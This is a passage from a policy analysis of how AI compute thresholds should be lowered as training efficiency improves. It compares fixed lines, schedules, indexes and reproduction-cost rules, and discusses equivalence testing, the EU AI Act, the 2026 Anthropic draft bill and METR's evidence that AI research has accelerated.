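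A narrow margin requires a long test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions:

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²,

where m is the margin and p is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a match and give an 80% chance of recognising two equally good models. On MMLU, Singh found that compressed copies typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of questions. Establishing a match would take 2,164 questions with a 2-point margin and 8,656 with a 1-point margin. Models that different companies trained separately probably disagree more often, and at 30% the 2-point margin would take about 4,600.

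Tests of dangerous abilities are much shorter than that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of AISI's collection of hacking challenges that had 71 tasks. If two models had different results on a fifth of those tasks, the test could establish that their scores match only to within about 13 percentage points. Repeated attempts at each task would reduce some of the noise but would not make the set of tasks more representative.

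The statute also has to settle what happens when a test is inconclusive. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence of equivalence, since the test may have been too small. A small test tends to leave the threshold too high if the agency has to prove a match, and to push it too low if the agency may assume a match until someone proves a difference. Requiring proof is the sounder rule, but only if the agency can afford tests large enough to supply it. Current practice is not encouraging. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

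### Compute spent on answering

A model can do better on a question by working longer. This work is usually measured by the number of tokens the model processes and produces. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in score |
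|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

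The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. The two big gains are also uncertain, by 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The effect is stronger in hacking. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the most capable models. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

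These effects are large enough to distort a threshold. Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens two groups of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The group trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the other needed 111,300. That is a ratio of about 14, although the paper's summary gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. If the agency tested R with the smaller token budget and later models with the larger one, it could lower the threshold tenfold without any improvement in training methods.

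Both models should therefore have the same budget, preferably measured in operations instead of tokens, because a model with a third of the active parameters uses only about five times as many operations to generate 14 times as many tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets. This gives the agency a curve for each model, and the curves may cross, since a new model M might do worse than R on small budgets and better on large ones. In a law about catastrophic misuse, M's weaker results on small budgets should not be decisive, because a determined attacker would give it a larger one. A more suitable rule would compare the best score each model reaches within a common budget limit, set at what a well-funded attacker could plausibly spend.

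### Tools, prompts and scoring

Some test conditions give a model more ability, while others only determine whether the examiner can read its answers. Mistakes in the second kind can change scores greatly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a cybersecurity benchmark whose software stopped recording at the first line break, before one reasoning model had given any answer. Fixing this and leaving the model room to finish raised its score by 85.9 points. In Singh's experiment, extracting the final answer differently from the same output raised a mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

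The agency should be free to correct such faults for each model, and it should treat a run without readable answers as void. Otherwise a newer model could fail to match R only because it formats its answers differently, and the threshold would stay too high.

Web access, programming tools and repeated attempts are different because they change what the model can accomplish. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. The statute should require the agency to keep these conditions as they were when it first measured R. If later models got better tools, the agency would mistake progress in tools for progress in training. The drawback is that after a few years the test will no longer resemble how people use models.

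### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it cannot separate them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower set of hacking tests, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If either were the reference model, those tests could not show whether a rival that also scored near the maximum was equally capable.

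Saturation is less of a problem when the reference model is older. If R scores 60% on a test and a newer model scores 99%, the agency does not need to know how much better the newer one is. It should pick tests on which R scores near the middle, because these remain usable however far the frontier advances. Saturation remains a problem for an index, which has to keep measuring the best models.

Leakage gets worse as a test ages. Once questions appear online, developers may train on them, even unintentionally. Suppose a model could answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It will score about 73%, and the extra 3 points are enough to turn a failure into a match when the margin is 2 points. The threshold would then fall because of memorised answers. Keeping the questions private helps, but the agency will eventually need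 new ones and will have to run R on them.

### A reference model that nobody can run

That is impossible if the developer has withdrawn R and kept its weights secret. Singh asks researchers to publish a model's result on every question, not only its total score. With such a record, an agency could still compare a new model with R question by question, but only on questions R had already answered.

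The agency could instead appoint a substitute that once matched R, but the margin allows each substitute to be slightly weaker than the one it replaces. If each is 2 points weaker, the fifth is 10 points below R, and the threshold falls because the standard is lower. Comparing a new model with R's recorded position on a combined scale avoids some of this decline but is less precise.

Settling the matter when choosing R would be safer. A model with published weights can stay available as long as someone maintains the software to run it. For a closed model, the statute could require the developer to deposit a working copy with the agency, which would have to protect it from theft.

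### The European definition

The rising standard for rebuttal in the EU AI Act comes from its definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. On a combined scale, the European condition would be

θ(M) ≥ max θ(N), over all models N that exist at time t,

whereas a fixed reference model requires θ(M) ≥ θ(R). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission does not take the phrase to mean "a fixed level of capabilities" and expects the level to change. The formula is stricter than the guidelines, which ask whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced.

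The difference becomes large within a few years. A new model at GPT-4's level would have been among the most advanced in 2023. By late 2025, after the release of GPT-5, the developer of such a model could have made a good case that it no longer was, but the model would still have matched GPT-4, the fixed reference.

Europe also has no margin or list of tasks. A developer that wants to rebut the presumption can submit actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's size and training data. Safeguards do not count in its favour. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary. Discretion works tolerably for deciding about one model at a time, and it lets the Commission consider uneven abilities as a whole. But a reproduction-cost threshold needs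 a definite yes or no on whether each candidate is equivalent, because the answer sets a number that binds everyone.

If the EU adopted a reproduction-cost threshold, the Act would also need a fixed standard for rebuttal. A threshold that followed the falling cost of matching GPT-4 would keep covering models of about that ability, but under the present definition most of their developers could rebut the classification by showing that their models were far behind the frontier.

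### Whether equivalence testing makes compute redundant

A regulator that can tell whether a model matches R could apply the law to every model that does, and ignore compute. The Center for Data Innovation favours a similar approach. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks, and update the definition regularly. The EU has some of the necessary powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market.

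The main reply is that compute still has an advantage as a first filter, because a developer can calculate it before training. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate it before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A capability test on the finished model would come too late for measures that have to be in place during training, such as security for the weights.

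Developers could forecast a model's capabilities before training it, as the EU allows in a rebuttal. But *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. Forecasts are therefore a weak basis for deciding which developers must notify the regulator, though they may be good enough to support an exemption that the regulator can later withdraw.

A compute threshold also reduces testing. The agency has to examine only the few models that might have matched R with unusually little compute, and the result applies to every developer. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so it could hardly test every new model in depth. The drawback is that one mistaken match can move the threshold for the whole industry, whereas a mistaken verdict under direct regulation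 affects only one model.

None of this justifies relying on compute once a model is finished. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) disagreed about how large a role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks. They also saw the present limits of model evaluations as an obstacle to capability thresholds, and equivalence tests rely on the same evaluations.

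## Whether the threshold should fall, and whom it then reaches

A schedule, an index and a reproduction cost all lower the threshold so that it keeps marking the same level of capability. If a legislature instead wants to cover the same small group of leading developers every year, the threshold has to rise as they train larger models.

The two aims diverge quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Suppose this growth continues from January 2027 while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

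| January | Line that keeps covering the leaders | Fixed line | Line that keeps marking one capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2030 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

By 2029 the rising threshold is 144 times as high as the falling one. A developer just under the rising threshold could then train a model that would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2027 methods.

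Heim and Koessler describe a rule under which the threshold would rise, because it is set at the compute of the largest model to date or at a tenth of it. They also think the EU AI Act favors a rising threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is tied to the most advanced models, so on their reading the Commission would have to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold as the frontier advances.

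### Reasons to leave the line alone or raise it

One argument for covering only the leading developers comes from *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. It argues that abilities such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. It says regulators should therefore set the threshold just above the models they already understand, test any model that crosses it, and raise it if they find nothing dangerous. If the threshold rises slowly, only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply.

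Pilz, Heim and Brown found in 2023 that more efficient training both spreads existing capabilities to more developers and lets the leaders advance further. If training becomes three times as efficient, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁵, and a leader with 10²⁷ can train one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷. The leader still has a hundred times as much compute, so it should still be the first to encounter new dangers.

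That holds only if developers that use more compute also build more capable models. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained some of its frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes this doubtful. A threshold based on the largest training runs could miss the most capable model if its developer is unusually efficient.

The argument also needs old capabilities to become less dangerous by the time smaller developers acquire them. Heim and Koessler give reasons why they might. Society could get better at managing attacks and failures, or AI could turn out to help defenders more than attackers. A simple formula shows how much adaptation the argument requires. Let a be the factor by which society's tolerance grows each year, measured in training compute with unchanged methods. If a is 2, society can cope next year with a model that took twice as much compute as the most powerful one it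 can cope with now. The threshold that holds risk constant is then

T(t) = T₀ × (a/g)^(t/12),

where g is again the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. With g at 3, the line should fall threefold a year if society does not adapt at all (a = 1), fall twofold if a is 1.5, and stay put if a is 3. To justify a line that rises fourfold a year with the leaders, a would have to be 12.

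Heim and Koessler say that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, which in this notation assumes that a is at least 1. But the factors they list can also increase risk, since malicious actors may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and models may help attackers more than defenders. Either change could push a below 1, and the threshold would then have to fall faster than the compute requirement.

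Nobody seems to have measured *a*, and it probably differs from one danger to another. Defenders can find and patch software flaws with the same models that attackers use. Protection against a biological attack takes longer. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) notes that surveillance systems, stockpiles and response capacity take years to build. A threshold aimed at biological weapons should therefore probably fall at close to the full rate, while one aimed at hacking might fall more slowly.

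Regulators may also learn that they were too cautious. Heim and Koessler point out that governments cover these models because they might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. If tests show that models at a certain level of capability pose little risk, the government should raise the threshold to target a higher level. The compute needed to reach that higher level also falls over time, so the threshold should then resume its decline from the new starting point.

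### How many models a falling line adds

The remaining argument for keeping the threshold where it is or raising it is the cost of regulation. Heim and Koessler warn that as methods improve, startups and academics, who can least afford the duties, become able to train models above a given capability, and regulators have more developers to oversee. More efficient training is therefore a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Cheaper chips are a reason only to raise it, since they only let more companies afford a given amount of compute. Heim and Koessler suspect that the two effects may be confused in the AI Act, which lists hardware efficiency among the grounds for changing its threshold. They acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare small developers also accepts more risk.

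Even a fixed threshold will cover many more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and 200 or more by 2030. Another forecast, built on Epoch AI's data, gives 90% intervals of 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. In the same forecast, a threshold kept at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

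Those intervals give a rough idea of how many more models a falling threshold would cover. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ in January 2027 and falls threefold each year is close to 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and about twice as many models are forecast to exceed 10²⁵ as 10²⁶. The true increase would be somewhat smaller, because the forecast counts every model above 10²⁵, including those trained while the legal threshold was still higher.

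If the threshold keeps falling, it would cover many more developers. The eight-month schedule would bring it to 10²³ FLOP in 2033. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an early count, found 81 models above that level and another 86 that might be, with training costs starting at hundreds of thousands of dollars. By 2033, the threshold would cover small startups and well-funded university groups, most of whose models would be far behind the frontier.

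These are counts of models, but much of the burden depends on the number of companies. A developer that trains ten models above the threshold needs only one safety framework. Under Anthropic's proposals, it would also publish one risk report every six months covering all its models. It would need a new system card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, only when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in a dangerous area or had materially weaker safeguards. If most of the additional models came from companies that the law already covers, doubling the number of models would increase the work by much less than 100%.

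### The 2026 dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic's June framework, written mainly for the US federal government, combines a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. It would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thinks the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. It does not propose a formula for lowering the 10²⁵ threshold.

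In October a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked to the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports a fuller version of his criticism from 30 November. Leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, so a line at 10²⁵ is about a hundred times too low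 to single them out. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them more easily than small rivals.

The figure of a hundred depends on which models one compares. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover them. Sacks's claim about the trend is better supported. At MIRI's price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million, which many startups can already raise. Cheaper chips will bring more startups above the threshold, and a falling threshold would do so faster.

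The size condition answers most of this objection, if the final law keeps it. A startup that spends $10 million on a training run and earns $50 million a year from AI would have no duties under the June framework, however far the compute threshold fell. Fixed costs would fall on large companies and spare their smaller competitors, the reverse of what Sacks fears. His "eventually" still has some force, because a company whose AI revenue starts at $50 million and doubles every year would pass the $500 million revenue threshold within four years. The framework adjusts that threshold for inflation, but this helps little because the industry is growing much faster than prices. Still, a company that earns $500 million a year from AI can afford to test its models.

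As compute gets cheaper, nearly every company above the size limits will also train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so which companies the law covers will depend almost entirely on the size condition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for designing the law that way, with a trigger such as a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and less weight on the features of any one model. Lowering the compute threshold in such a law would add few companies. It would mainly add smaller models from the same large developers.

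The draft also had critics who wanted a stronger law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that the draft is too rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and because the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could impose stronger rules. If only Congress could change the compute threshold too, 10²⁵ would become more lenient every year and no state could correct it.

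### What the size condition leaves uncovered

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it supported exemptions for startups and smaller companies partly because they are "less likely to develop powerful models". Algorithmic progress steadily weakens that reason. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million 25 months later, even if chips get no cheaper.

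The exemption also covers larger companies than the word "startup" suggests. A company with little revenue could spend $900 million a year on AI research and remain outside the June framework. At MIRI's price, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about a ninth of that. Investors could therefore fund a laboratory that trains models at the American states' threshold but has no duties under the federal law until it starts to sell them at scale.

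The test also exempts a small company that distils a stronger model, or one that publishes the weights of a dangerous model and earns almost nothing from it. Lowering the compute threshold doesn't affect these developers, because they never meet the test's other condition. If a legislature lowers the threshold because dangerous capabilities are spreading to smaller developers, exempting those developers defeats much of the purpose. The lower threshold would still cover more of the efficient models from large companies, which is worthwhile, as Anthropic's disclosure shows, but is a narrower aim.

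One compromise would follow SB 53, which uses company size only to decide who owes the strictest duties. A new law could impose a light duty on anyone who trains a model above the falling threshold and reserve the expensive duties for large companies.

### Reporting, safety duties and bans

The case for a falling threshold is strongest for reporting requirements. A developer that has trained a harmless model loses little by sending the regulator its compute figure and a few test results, so it matters less if the threshold is somewhat too low. The regulator learns how far older capabilities have spread, which it needs to know to judge whether society is adapting to them. There is little reason to exempt small companies from filing a short notice, at least until the threshold falls so far that the regulator receives more notices than its staff can read.

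Duties to test models, hire outside evaluators and protect the weights from theft cost much more. For these duties, a falling threshold makes sense for dangers to which society adapts slowly, and only if a developer can be exempted by showing that its model is harmless. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute if the regulator can lift them later. Governments could also pay some of the cost. Anthropic's framework suggests public funding for independent evaluators and, ideally, a government agency able to do the evaluations itself. If small developers could have their models tested at public expense, there would be less need to exempt them.

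The argument for holding capability constant is simplest for a ban. If a model is too dangerous for anyone to build, it is no less dangerous once a small company can afford it, so it would make no sense to ban only large companies from building it. But a misplaced threshold also does the most damage in a ban, because it forbids harmless research outright. Heim and Koessler object to letting compute alone decide which safeguards a model needs, and their objection is stronger against a ban. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act against a model if its evaluation is missing or inadequate, or if the model is found to pose significant catastrophic risk, but not because of its compute alone. A falling threshold for a ban therefore suits only governments that would rather forbid many safe models than permit one that could lead to extinction, which is the judgment behind MIRI's treaty.

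## How closely each design tracks real progress

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the target capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a law sets its initial threshold at that value. If the compute needed then falls twofold, threefold or sixfold every year, the correct threshold at the end of 2029 is 1.25 × 10²⁵, 3.7 × 10²⁴ or 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively.

### Three years at a steady rate

In this comparison, the schedule halves the threshold every eight months. The index and the reproduction-cost threshold change every January, using data that are six months old. For now, the comparison assumes that the index measures progress perfectly. No study seems to have measured how far a reproduction estimate typically misses, so the comparison assumes that the agency's estimate is either half or twice the true figure. That range is slightly wider than the error from the long extrapolation described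 earlier, and about as wide as the uncertainty over GPT-4's training compute.

The table gives the threshold error at the start and end of 2029, the third year.

| Rule | 2-fold yearly fall | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10²⁶ | 4 to 8 | 9 to 27 | 36 to 216 |
| Eight-month schedule | 0.5 to 0.35 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| Yearly index | 1.4 to 2.8 | 1.7 to 5.2 | 2.4 to 14.7 |
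| Yearly index, projected forward | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 2.4 |
| Reproduction cost, estimate half the truth | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 7.3 |
| Reproduction cost, estimate twice the truth | 2.8 to 5.7 | 3.5 to 10.4 | 4.9 to 29 |

The schedule lowers the threshold 2.83-fold a year, so it tracks progress closely if the compute needed to reach the target capability really falls threefold a year. If that compute falls sixfold a year, the threshold ends about 9.5 times too high, and a developer could reach that capability with about a tenth of the compute that would trigger the law. If it falls twofold a year, the threshold ends about 2.8 times too low.

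The index does not depend on a lucky guess. Its error comes entirely from the delay described earlier. Under a sixfold fall, the error grows from a factor of 2.4 just after an update to 14.7 just before the next. Halving both the age of the data and the time between updates would reduce 14.7 to its square root, 3.8.

A single year can flatter or punish a rule, so it helps to average over all three. The average should treat a threshold twice too high and one half as high as it should be as equally wrong. Taking the size of the logarithm of the threshold error e(t), averaging it over three years and converting back to a factor does this:

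average error = exp( (1/3) ∫₀³ |ln e(t)| dt ), with t in years.

| Rule | 2-fold yearly fall | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10²⁶ | 2.8 | 5.2 | 14.7 |
| Eight-month schedule | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Yearly index | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Yearly index, projected forward | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Reproduction cost, off by a factor of two | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 | 2.8 to 7.1 |
| Reproduction cost, projected forward | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

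At first, the eight-month schedule tracks progress more closely than the plain yearly index at all three rates, even though the index measures progress without error and the schedule is badly wrong about two of the rates. This advantage fades because the schedule's error keeps growing and the index's does not. The index's average error since the start of the law falls below the schedule's in the fourth year if the true rate is twofold and in the fifth if it is sixfold.

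The low end of the plain reproduction-cost range is partly accidental, because an estimate that is too low makes the threshold stricter and so offsets the leniency caused by delay. An agency should not count on this offset, since estimates based on demonstrated training runs will more often be too high.

Projecting the latest measured rate forward offsets most of the index's delay and makes it the best rule in the table when the compute needed falls twofold or sixfold a year, but the forecast can be wrong. Suppose the compute needed falls sixfold a year until the end of June 2028 and then stops falling. The plain index would be exactly right throughout 2029, but the projected index would include another sixfold fall and be six times too strict until January 2030, when the agency could first correct it.

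With real measurements, the index would also no longer track progress perfectly. In the benchmark method from Ho and colleagues, an agency that underestimated the return to compute, k, by 20% would overstate the logarithm of progress by 25% and mistake a threefold yearly fall for a roughly fourfold one. A 20% error is smaller than the gap between their average k and the lowest of their three values. Leaving aside the delay, this error would make the threshold half as high as it should be once the index covered two and a half years of progress at a threefold rate, or a year and a half at a sixfold rate. The error assumed for the reproduction estimate, a factor of two, does not grow in this way.

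If progress is steady and legislators guess its rate well, the schedule is the most accurate design. Over three years, the eight-month version is more accurate than even a perfectly measured, projected index when the true fall is between about 2.3-fold and 3.8-fold a year. That interval includes the central estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* but only part of the report's range, and it excludes the sixfold and tenfold estimates based on more recent models. Outside that interval, a projected index is better at first, and a projected reproduction-cost threshold becomes better once errors in the measured rate have built up.

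### Savings that depend on the size of the run

These calculations assume that progress is the same for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives good reason to doubt that. The regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and in the paper Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced that gain.

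They began with a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones, such as earlier methods for normalising signals inside the network or for adjusting its parameters during training. After each change they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than twofold, and together they saved less than tenfold. Published estimates for innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, which left a factor of several hundred unexplained.

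To explain it, they trained models of many sizes, the largest with about 29 million parameters, and fitted the relation between loss and compute for each type:

L = 1.9 + aC^(−γ).

| Type of model | γ |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the modern components save about the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. The LSTM has a smaller exponent, so its disadvantage grows with size. With these figures, each tenfold increase in the training budget roughly doubles the factor by which switching from an LSTM to a transformer reduces the compute needed.

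The other change that depended on scale was in how developers divided their compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave influential advice to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, the team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that following the later advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

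They extrapolated these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold, the new division of compute between model size and training text cut it 3.7-fold, and everything else cut it about 2.6-fold. Together these give roughly 3,360-fold over the period, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

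An agency could easily measure progress at the wrong scale, because small models are cheap to train and easy to compare. If the two rates continued, an index based on runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP would lower the threshold 2.3-fold in three years, while the compute required at the larger scale would fall about ninefold. The threshold would then be about four times too high, even if the agency updated it without delay.

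An index can instead overstate progress if the agency compares new models with an outdated type. Suppose developers keep the same methods for several years and only train larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, because the transformer's advantage over it grows with the size of the training run. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the measured gain is zero.

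The compute threshold should not fall here, because nobody has found a way to reach the target capability with less compute. An index that used the LSTM as its baseline would lower the threshold more than fourfold in three years.

Measuring A near the threshold's scale avoids the worst of this, but that scale changes as the threshold falls. If the threshold starts at 10²⁶ and falls sixfold each year, it drops below 5 × 10²³ within three years, and a method that saves a lot of compute only in the largest runs matters less and less. The agency would have to keep changing the scale at which it measures progress, and then link measurements taken at different scales.

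A reproduction-cost threshold needs no such adjustment if the reference model has roughly the target capability, because the estimate already includes whatever a method saves at that scale. Applying a much weaker model's rate of decline to a larger threshold would lose this benefit, and the error could be large. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 1.5-fold a year, compared with three- to fivefold for GPT-4, although the two figures cover different years. Over three years, the GPT-2 rate would lower a threshold 3.4-fold, while the low end of the GPT-4 range would lower it 27-fold.

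Even a well-chosen reference model helps little if the agency estimates the cost of reproducing it from small test runs. A method that saves compute only at large scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in those runs, so the agency might leave it out of the training recipe it scales up.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The experiments used tiny models, and the extrapolation to 2023 budgets spans several orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. That range, equivalent to 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, remains even when the researchers hold the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these variants. But the researchers did not experiment with different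 training data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

### A sudden drop in the requirement

If two changes produced most of the gain in a decade, the compute needed for a fixed capability probably fell in large steps. Those steps were harder to see at the frontier because the benefit of transformers kept growing as developers built larger models, so one invention from 2017 could look like years of gradual progress. A threshold tied to one level of capability has to account for these sudden drops.

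Suppose the requirement stays at 10²⁶ FLOP until 1 April 2028, drops 27-fold that day when a new method appears, and then stays level. By the end of 2029, it has fallen as much as it would have at a steady threefold rate.

| Rule | Just before the drop | Just after | During 2029 | Average error over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month schedule | 0.27 | 7.4 | 3.4 falling to 1.2 | 2.5 |
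| Yearly index | 1 | 27 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Yearly index, projected forward | 1 | 27 | 0.04 | 6.8 |

The schedule is nearly four times too strict before the drop and seven times too lenient after it. It finishes close to the right value only because the drop happens to be about as large as three years of scheduled decline. The plain index is wrong only during the nine months before the January update.

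The projected index does far worse, because it treats the jump as a yearly rate and projects another 27-fold fall in 2029. Capping each update at tenfold, as suggested earlier, would put the 2029 threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.7 times too lenient instead of 27 times too strict. Averaging the rate over several years before projecting it would also help, though the index would then respond more slowly to a lasting change.

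Yearly reproduction estimates would change on the same dates as the plain index, and each would carry additional error. But the agency would not have to wait for January. One verified match to the reference model at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would justify a change, whereas updating an index more often brings more false alarms.

If the statute required the agency to lower the threshold within three months of a verified match, the 27-fold error would last three months instead of nine. Even if estimates were off by a factor of two the rest of the time, the average error over three years would be about 2, lower than for any rule in the table. An unprojected reproduction-cost threshold that the agency can update between regular dates is therefore the most accurate design when progress comes in jumps.

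The benefit depends on someone using the new method to train a model near R's level and disclosing the compute. A laboratory is more likely to use it first in its largest run, which may produce a model far more capable than R. The agency would then know that something had changed but would still have to estimate how much compute the method saves at R's level.

### Acceleration, and what METR measured

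METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives the best public evidence so far that progress has sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

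The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarises METR's assessment, reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

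If a capability score starts rising twice as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the compute needed for a given capability must fall more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that capability depends on the amount of training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it, so efficiency has to account for all of the extra progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that efficiency would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

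The scale built by Ho and colleagues gives a similar result. They found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Better methods and data contributed 0.297 of that, which leaves 0.253 for larger training runs. If the total doubles to 1.10 and larger runs still contribute 0.253, methods and data must contribute 0.847, about 2.9 times as much as before.

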